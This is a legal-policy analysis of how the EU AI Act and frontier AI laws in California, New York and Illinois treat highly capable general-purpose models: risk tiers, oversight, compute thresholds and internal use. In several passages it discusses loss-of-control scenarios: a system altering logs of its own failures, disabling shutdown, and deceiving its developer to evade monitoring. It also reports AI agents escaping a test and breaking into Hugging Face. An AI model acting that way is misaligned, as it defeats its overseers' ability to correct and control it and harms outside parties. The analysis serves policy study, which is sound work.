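Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, thinks the new category is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach, which would regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology itself. Technologies with the same effects would then get the same treatment, and the law would not need revision whenever a new one appeared. If a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, she suffers the same harm whether the program is a simple formula or the most capable AI model. Ebers also wants regulators to weigh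 the benefits of AI, including what society loses by using too little of it. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported his research, though he describes the work as independent.

Ebers is right about the hiring program, but his case is weaker for systems that might escape control, partly because of his own distinctions. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Ebers distinguishes quantifiable risks from uncertainties, and he concedes that risk-based regulation has trouble with unknown risks and usually needs other rules alongside it. Nobody can give a well-founded probability that people will lose control of a system more capable than any yet built. Rules for general-purpose models could supplement the risk tiers, even if they do not belong within them.

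The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since added capability to the criteria for the Act's most severe tier. The change was a response to "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and not to AGI. From 2 December 2026, a firm may not release a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to a system intended for something else if its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical changes, and the firm has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

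Article 5's ban on nudification can cover a general image generator sold to advertising agencies because of what the system can do. A legislature could use the same structure for cyberattacks by barring firms from releasing a system that reproducibly breaks into computers unless it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. Such a rule would not require a definition of human level. However, it would still let firms develop the underlying capability, as the nudification ban explicitly does by restricting only release and use.

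### Foreseeing the risks of a general system

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them. Teichmann explains that the provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A provider that cannot do this should not deploy the system. The Act gives no figure for how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable.

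The provider of a program that only ranks job applicants can make a fairly complete list of its risks. The program might favour men, mark down foreign degrees or misread a career break. The provider can test for each of these before release.

A general system makes the list of uses to assess much longer. Suppose that a firm assesses 1,000 uses and has a 99.9% chance of judging each one correctly. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it has judged all of them correctly is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so it would probably misjudge at least one. Combinations of uses would add risks that no single assessment covers.

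The makers of a system that outperforms them cannot foresee everything it will do, because part of its value is that it finds solutions they would not have found. This need not be dangerous. Deep Blue's engineers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would only make chess moves. A provider can likewise limit an applicant-ranking system to producing a list of names, with no access to the internet or other programs. Article 9 seems workable for a very capable system limited in this way. It is much harder to apply to an agent that can send messages, run code and spend money.

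The Act's coverage of misuse also has an odd gap, because a provider has to consider misuse only if its system is already high-risk. A firm that has successfully excluded every high-risk use has no duty under Article 9 to estimate how many customers will ignore the exclusions, though if many do, the Commission might re-examine how the firm presents the system.

### Overseeing a system that outperforms its overseer

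Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The obvious method is to have someone check each result and overrule the bad ones, which works well as long as that person has better judgment than the system.

Suppose that a system is right about whether to interview an applicant 90% of the time, a recruiter is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 34% of applicants. In those cases the system is right

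$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\%$$

of the time. If the recruiter overrules the system whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If the recruiter always defers, the employer is paying somebody to click "approve". Volume makes things worse: at one minute per application, 10,000 applications would take the recruiter about 21 working days.

The best reply is that people already oversee tools and experts they cannot match. People can check a calculator without being able to calculate as fast. A hospital board with no surgeons can supervise surgeons by looking at death rates, asking other surgeons to review cases and suspending those with poor results. A client who knows no law can dismiss a solicitor. None of these overseers could do the work themselves, but they can assess the results and act on them.

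This reply is largely convincing for hiring. An auditor who could not rank the applicants can still count how many men and women the system recommended. If it chose 30% of the men and 15% of the women, the employer needs an explanation. The recruiter's 70% is also only an average, and someone who is worse overall may be better at spotting particular mistakes, such as a system treating a prison librarian as a former prisoner. So the recruiter should look for known kinds of errors and leave most close decisions to the system. Rejections remain difficult to check because the employer never learns how those applicants would have done in the job.

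The comparison with experts also relies on conditions that may not last. The hospital board can ask a second surgeon because there are others as good as the first. Many people could also check a system that only matches the median professional, but a second opinion on a superintelligence's work would have to come from another AI system, which might make the same mistakes. Surgeons also have careers to lose, and they cannot rewrite the hospital's records of their patients' deaths, whereas a system that can break into computers might be able to alter the records of its own failures.

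People overseeing a system far more capable than they are would have to rely less on judging its answers and more on restricting what it can access. They would need logs that the system cannot alter and a means of shutting it down that it cannot disable. They might also need expertise to know when to shut it down. The Act applies the same duty of human oversight to such a system as to a basic CV filter, if both have the same purpose. A trained recruiter may be able to oversee the filter, but nobody has yet shown what adequate oversight of the more capable system would require.

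### The example system in three settings

The company first sells its system as a general assistant. Under Article 50, it must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The law firm COBALT (2026) stresses that these transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although others were postponed. If the company released the system before that date, it has until 2 December 2026 to comply with the separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

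Whether the assistant is also high-risk depends on the firm's marketing. If the firm advertises it for all office work without limits, the draft guidelines would make it high-risk, and the firm would have to prepare for every Annex III use the system can feasibly perform. Most firms would presumably write exclusions instead. Either way, the system's ability to break into computers does not affect its tier, because neither Article 5 nor Annex III lists that ability.

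An employer then uses the system to rank job applicants, which is plainly a high-risk use. If the firm offered the system for recruitment, it is the provider and the employer is a deployer, but if it had excluded recruitment, the employer becomes the provider. That may also change who supervises the system. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has generally supervised systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most others. A national authority would therefore probably supervise an employer that turns somebody else's system into a recruitment tool.

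The high-risk duties will not apply to either company before 2 December 2027, and they may not apply then. The European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI developers rarely leave a product unchanged for long, so disputes will probably concern which updates are significant. Adding the memory that the example system lacks would surely be a significant change, but a slight improvement to the same model is a harder case.

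In the remaining setting, which came earlier, only the firm's own staff used the system for three months. The Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The firm had not yet placed anything on the market, and if it did all its work outside the EU, it had not put the system into service in the EU either.

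If the firm were in Paris, it would have to consider whether its own use counted as putting the system into service. Even if it did, the tier would depend on what the staff used the system for. Ranking job applicants would be high-risk, but AI research would not, because Annex III does not list it. A system that spent months inside the firm helping to build its successor could therefore be treated no more strictly under the tiers than a spam filter.

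## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models

Chapter V of the AI Act takes account of how capable an AI system is, which matters little in the Act's risk tiers. It regulates general-purpose AI models, the trained networks inside products such as ChatGPT, regardless of how customers later use them.

The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition to the Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the rules for these models as among the most controversial points in the talks, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

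### Which models count as general-purpose

The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This standard is far lower than the one for "artificial general intelligence", despite the similar name. OpenAI's GPT-4 comfortably meets the legal standard with an AGI Score of only 27.

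Experts do not always distinguish general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell used "general-purpose AI" in a Cambridge talk to mean a model that could quickly learn to perform well in any task environment, which is much closer to AGI.

The original Act defined 68 terms, but not AGI or superintelligence, and the articles that classify models do not mention them. Reaching human level therefore triggers no duty under these rules.

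The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a stand-in for generality: training compute above 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought it unfeasible to list every ability that makes a model general. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that a firm can estimate fairly easily. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word). A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

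The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only a first test of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. An exceptionally versatile model can qualify even if its developer used less than 10^23 FLOP.

### Other models as the standard

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class mainly because it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3 defines these by comparison with other models rather than with humans, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

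This avoids the argument about which people to test, but the standard changes whenever somebody builds a better model. If progress had stopped in 2023, GPT-4 would still have high-impact capabilities today, although it was well below human level at most things. A model that outperforms every expert could fail the definition if progress continues far beyond human level and its competitors are better still, even though it would be just as able to break into computers.

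A superintelligent model would surely fall into the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models if it were the most advanced of its time. The Act has no higher class, so the model would be in the same class as chatbots that were only the best of their year. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that this either-or classification abandons proportionality, the central idea of a risk-based law.

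To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the firms that build on the model and on each other's products.

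These conditions exclude risks that weaker models also pose. Inventing false quotations, for example, is hardly specific to the most advanced models, however much trouble it causes. A model that only its developer uses has no downstream customers, so a lawyer could argue that nothing can spread along its value chain, even if the model could copy itself onto other people's computers. The European Commission would probably resist such a narrow reading, since its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists loss of control over a model among the systemic risks.

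### How a model enters the class

Most models will enter the class through their training compute. The European Commission's *Article 51* page states that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission's *Recital 111* explains that this total covers all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

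The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. In the same notification, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. A developer might succeed if its training run failed and produced an expensive model with limited capabilities. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class.

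The Commission can designate a model even if nobody has told it about the model, whereas the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has to wait for the developer to act.

The Commission also accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, so it can designate a model below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists these criteria, including the model's parameters, data, compute, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

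Annex XIII also contains the Act's closest equivalent to a test for AGI. When the Commission considers benchmark results, it can look at how many tasks a model performs without further training, how well it learns new ones and how autonomous it is. Unlike the AGI Score, the annex attaches no weights to these abilities and sets no pass mark, so two officials could apply it correctly to the same model and reach different decisions.

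A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must present new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class while protecting trade secrets.

The Act instructs the Commission to amend its thresholds, including the 10^25 figure, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks. The Commission does this through delegated acts, secondary rules that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, though the Act still contained it on 27 July 2026. This amendment process partly provides the "definitional sovereignty" that Aguilera Briones wanted, since a public body controls the revisions and elected politicians can stop them.

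### What the provider must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models in the systemic-risk class. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (RGPD, *Article 55*). They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

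Under these rules, a provider notifies the Commission but does not need a licence. No level of capability makes a model illegal, and Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk is too much.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance until European standards are ready. A provider that does not must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Several AI companies signed the code, but Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

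The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code also lists factors that make such risks more likely, including, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, the ability to automate AI research. European regulation therefore addresses the first step of Good's intelligence explosion, though not superintelligence itself. The list also covers a model's tendencies, such as power-seeking, which Burnell and colleagues left out of their tests.

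Recital 110 of the Act mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Khutsishvili's complaint that the Act borrows its vocabulary from AI safety research without dealing with basic concepts such as alignment and control is therefore a little unfair. But a recital only explains a law and cannot impose a duty by itself, so these concepts are addressed mainly in the Code.

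The code of practice gives companies a good deal of discretion. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, in which it sets levels of risk based on capabilities and decides which are acceptable. It promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. Because the promise includes development, it is stronger than one that covers only release and use. But a firm that wants to continue can write lenient criteria, and the Commission would then have to show that they were inadequate.

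*The EU AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, predicted this difficulty. It objected that companies would evaluate their own models and report on themselves, and it called for compulsory outside evaluation before both development and deployment. The Code has since partly met this demand by asking signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions. Developers still do not need outside approval to start a training run.

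### Training and internal use

It is unclear whether Chapter V applies while only the developer has access to a model, because several parts of the Act conflict. A model can do a lot in that time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

| Period | Grounds for applying the rules | Grounds against |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Duty to notify early; Article 55 covers risks from development | Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release or first use |
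| Internal use in the EU | "Putting into service" includes a firm's own use; Recital 97 | The definition excludes models used for research or development before release; Article 2(6) excludes purely scientific research |
| Internal use outside the EU | Article 2(1)(c) covers systems whose output people use in the EU | The firm has put nothing into service in the EU |

The guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, according to PPC Land. The law firm Freshfields says that providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout that lifecycle. The Code accordingly calls for signatories to run lighter evaluations at set points during the lifecycle, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

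However, the Act defines a model's provider as a firm that both develops the model and places it on the market, so a firm that trains a model but never releases it is not a provider. If a firm does release its model, the duties also cover the period when it was training the model. Whether the firm had to assess a risk in March can therefore depend on whether it puts the model on sale in December. A careful firm will assume from the start that the duties apply, but the Commission would have trouble enforcing them before the release.

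Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it does. The Act applies to AI systems that a firm puts into service, expressly including those for its own use in the EU. That rule covers systems rather than models, but under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff generally need such a system to use a model, so regular internal use would be enough for the model to count as placed on the market.

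Recital 97 makes an exception for models used for purely internal processes that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. But the recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise lists the absence of systemic risk as one of the conditions for the exception.

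The weak point in this case is the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This could mean models that are being researched, such as an unfinished prototype that engineers are still adjusting, or models used to do research, such as a finished model that designs its successor. On the second reading, the Act would exclude the use that most worries people who fear a fast intelligence explosion. Recital 97 is narrower, because it excludes only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but a court would give more weight to the definition.

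Article 2(6) raises a similar problem. It exempts AI that a firm develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo Research argues that research aimed at a product does not qualify, citing the EU's law on chemicals, which separates laboratory experiments from product development. On this reading, a model that simulates fruit fly flight would be exempt, but one that helps build a firm's next commercial chatbot would not. A firm would also lose the exemption if its lawyers used its research model to draft contracts. Apollo Research admits that the Commission could interpret scientific research more broadly.

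The Act seems best read as covering internal use in the EU. The first meaning of "used for research" fits better with a law under which systemic-risk models should always be subject to its obligations, and the second would let a developer avoid the rules by using its most capable model for the most sensitive task. But most of the leading AI companies do their research outside the EU, where even a ruling that the Act covers internal use might not apply. Article 2(1)(c) could help if staff in an EU office used the model's output, but a company that wanted to be certain of avoiding the Act could deny that office access. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly refers to internal use.

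The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so they harmed an outside company before OpenAI had released them to anybody.

OpenAI's best defence under the Act would be Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 3 defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. A closed test from which the model escapes does not fit that definition, even if the model then attacks another company's computers. The Commission's best answer would be that Article 55 includes risks from development, but it could use that article only once the model, or perhaps a later version of it, was on the EU market, long after the break-in.

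### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them. According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties started have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

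Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. It can request documents and information from a provider, demand access to a model to test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can take the model off the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for supplying misleading information or refusing access.

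A fine of three per cent of a year's revenue equals about eleven days of sales. A company in a close race with its competitors might accept that fine to skip a slow safety evaluation. Losing the EU market would cost far more, but it is no threat to a company that has not yet released the model there.

To use these powers well, the Commission needs to know when something is wrong. On 31 July 2026, it opened its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which lets a firm that builds its own AI system on someone else's model report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55. A victim of an attack by a model cannot use the channel unless they also build on that model. Nobody outside the developer builds on an unreleased model, so the channel will probably provide little information about internal use. The scientific panel would face a similar problem,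 since outsiders generally see such models only by invitation, as METR did at Anthropic.

### Whether "systemic risk" is too vague

Carey thinks the concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. He points out that the term has a fairly settled meaning in finance, where it refers to the risk that one bank's failure will bring down others, as happened in 2008. In AI, it covers harms ranging from damage to infrastructure to the erosion of democracy, most of which are still speculative. He argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" as a label for what they did not know and then left companies to decide what it covers.

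He also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. The systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider, but harm usually comes from a system that someone has built around the model. If a customer gives a model that seems harmless a bank account and the ability to run code, the resulting system may escape close supervision unless its purpose is on the high-risk list.

Khutsishvili makes almost the opposite criticism, that the Act's categories are too rigid and treat a changing field as if scientists had already worked out how to classify it. She would prefer provisional categories that expert bodies keep under review.

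Gstrein and colleagues accept that the definition of a general-purpose model will need more interpretation, but suggest that lawmakers may have chosen it for its flexibility. They describe the Act as a move from reacting to technology to governing it in advance. Recital 111 supports this view because it provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware change. A law that defined systemic risk by listing people's concerns in 2021 would have missed much of what AI agents can do now, and might have needed an amendment as slow and contested as the Digital Omnibus.

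The flexible wording does less harm in determining which firms are in the class. A developer knows roughly how much compute it has used, so most firms can tell from the presumption whether they are included. Khutsishvili's objection to fixed categories is also weaker here, because the Commission can change the compute threshold. Carey's objection is stronger when applied to the duties of firms in the class. To fine a provider for failing to reduce loss-of-control risk, the Commission would have to show that the provider's measures were inadequate, when researchers do not agree on what adequate measures would be. The Commission would have a much easier case against a firm that had never notified it or had done no evaluation at all.

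The gap between models and systems has narrowed since Carey wrote, because the AI Office now generally supervises both when the same company built them. The gap remains when the customer and the model's developer are different companies.

### The example system in the systemic-risk class

Under the risk tiers, the example system's treatment depended on its advertising. Its treatment under Chapter V is much more certain because the firm trained the model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 800 times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model and eight times the threshold for systemic risk.

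If training took 80 days at a steady rate, the model passed 10^25 FLOP on day 10. But the firm must have known before it began that the model would do so, because it had to reserve that much computing in advance. Assuming it planned to sell the model in the EU, its two weeks to notify the Commission probably started on the day it settled the training plan.

The firm could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that the system only matches the median professional and forgets everything between tasks. Neither argument helps much, because the standard is how the model compares with other models. Showing that competitors' models are far ahead would help more, but the firm would still have to explain why a model that breaks into computers without help poses no systemic risk.

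The firm might have produced the same capabilities with 9 × 10^24 FLOP by using a more efficient method. The presumption would not apply then, but the duty to notify could still apply, because it covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The firm would have to make that comparison itself. If it decided that its model fell short, the Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII, but only if someone noticed that the model might qualify.

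By release, the firm must have evaluated the model, assessed the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, and secured the model against theft. The model's ability to break into computers did not affect its risk tier, but it matters under these rules. If the firm neglected these duties, the Commission could fine it up to $60 million, 3% of its $2 billion revenue.

The three months of internal use are still the hardest part. If the staff worked in Paris, the Commission could argue that the firm had put its system into service and that the duties had begun. The firm would reply that it had used the model for research before release, and a court would have to choose between the two meanings of that phrase. If all the staff worked in California, the Commission might have been notified of a model that could hack and do AI research, but have no clear power to act until the firm began selling in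 Europe.

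## State laws in California, New York and Illinois that regulate frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. None of the laws mentions AGI or superintelligence. Instead, they identify developers by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The largest of these developers must write down which capabilities would be dangerous and what they will do about them, and they face fines if they break their own rules.

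### Three versions of one law

California acted first. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely resembles California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors.

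The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

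Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents, but the clauses that set the main fines name only the large ones. The revenue test for being "large" leaves a gap, because a laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework.

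| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
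| Maximum main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The laws define the danger by its consequences. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious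 crime such as murder or theft, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

People worry most that a superintelligence would evade control, and these laws address that risk without defining superintelligence. They cover a model that evades its developer's control and shuts down a power grid, regardless of how intelligent the model is. They compare models with people only in the phrase "expert-level", which applies to help with weapons, a subject on which testers can consult experts.

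The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the definition of risk. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

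OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to California only if the models had deceived the company to escape its controls, and its lawyers could have argued about whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". A law written to give the state early warning should not allow that argument. Illinois and New York shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours but kept the same list of incidents.

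### How a company's promises become enforceable

Before SB 53, the leading AI companies had voluntarily published safety frameworks. A typical framework sets separate capability thresholds for fields such as cyberattack, biological weapons and AI research, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches each one. These narrower thresholds replace the single milestone of AGI. A model can reach the cyberattack threshold without reaching the one for biological weapons, and the company does not have to decide whether the model is generally intelligent.

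SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

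In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to have a level called Critical or to put Astra in it, but the law fines a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The decision therefore made any safeguards that OpenAI's framework promised for that level legally enforceable. California's attorney general could have sued if OpenAI had released Astra without those safeguards, or if it had told the public that Astra was below the level without reasonable grounds to think so.

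The law's obvious weakness is that the company writes the rules it has to follow. It can set high thresholds, promise little and change the rules later. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could relax a threshold, release a model under the new rule the next day and disclose the change weeks later. The state might argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, had become a misleading statement, but nobody has tested this argument in court. The law may also encourage vague promises, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise one.

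Companies set thresholds for models that can automate AI research, since such models could speed up everything else, but automated AI research is not one of the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk. Because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, a company that ignored its own AI-research threshold could claim that the threshold was never part of its legal framework. The better reading is that the threshold does belong in the framework, because faster AI research makes it more likely that a model will evade control. A legislature could settle the question with a short amendment.

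Illinois tries to address the problem of companies assessing themselves by requiring independent audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and payment must not depend on the result. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. METR, which worked at Anthropic by invitation, had no comparable right. However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its framework, and does not have to judge the quality of the framework, so a company with a weak one can pass every year.

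### Why legislators count compute

SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under the law's criteria, the definitions should be simple, let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. A definition based on AGI would meet none of these criteria. For example, developers couldn't determine before training whether they were covered, because a model can't be tested on human jobs until it exists.

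A compute threshold is predictable, verifiable and hard to cross by accident. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A developer with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. It would have to reserve the chips months ahead, so it would know that it was going to cross the threshold, and an inspector could check the cloud provider's invoices. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, which no university department would spend by accident.

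A developer qualifies as soon as it starts training, so its duties can begin long before release. All three states' laws explicitly address internal use, while the EU's rules are unclear about it.

These laws use compute only to determine which developers must check for danger, so the compute threshold can be defended even though compute does not measure danger. The capability thresholds in the company's framework then determine what the company must do. If the compute threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and evaluations, which is a tolerable burden for a firm with $500 million in revenue.

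### What compute misses

Training compute is only loosely related to a model's ability, and the relation changes every year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. OpenAI had found that it could get better performance from a smaller model by using more compute in the later stages of training. A law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

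Developers also learn to get the same result from less computing. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 10^25 after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

With a threefold yearly gain, that takes about 2.1 years. Published estimates of the gain range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how well a model predicts text, and others measure how efficiently a newer model can match an older one's benchmark scores. At 60 times a year, it takes less than seven months, which is shorter than the year between California's annual reviews.

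How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If legislators want to monitor the newest capabilities, a high threshold may work for years, because the leading companies usually use efficiency gains to build better models. If they want to monitor every model that can help build a biological weapon, a fixed threshold misses more each year as smaller firms learn to build such models below it. California's legislature knowingly chose the first aim. It found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

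There are also ways to avoid reaching the computing threshold. The EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but the state definitions do not mention it. A developer could use a very large model to generate training data for a small one, which might then gain much of the large model's ability while staying below the threshold. The states also do not count computing that a model uses after training. Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize changed the software around it, with no further training.

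### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it guards its secrets, how it uses unreleased models and whether its managers listen to safety staff. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole bank, not just at loans above a certain size.

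This would solve the GPT-5 problem, since OpenAI's coverage would not depend on how much computing power its next model uses. It would also exempt a small firm that adapts another company's large model.

The main objection to using spending as the test is that a small company can build a dangerous model, and efficiency gains make this more likely every year. A carmaker, meanwhile, might spend billions on driver assistance without ever building a model that could design a virus, so the law would still need to describe the kind of AI it covers. Companies could also move research into a subsidiary or relabel it as product development, although rules on affiliates and accounting would limit this.

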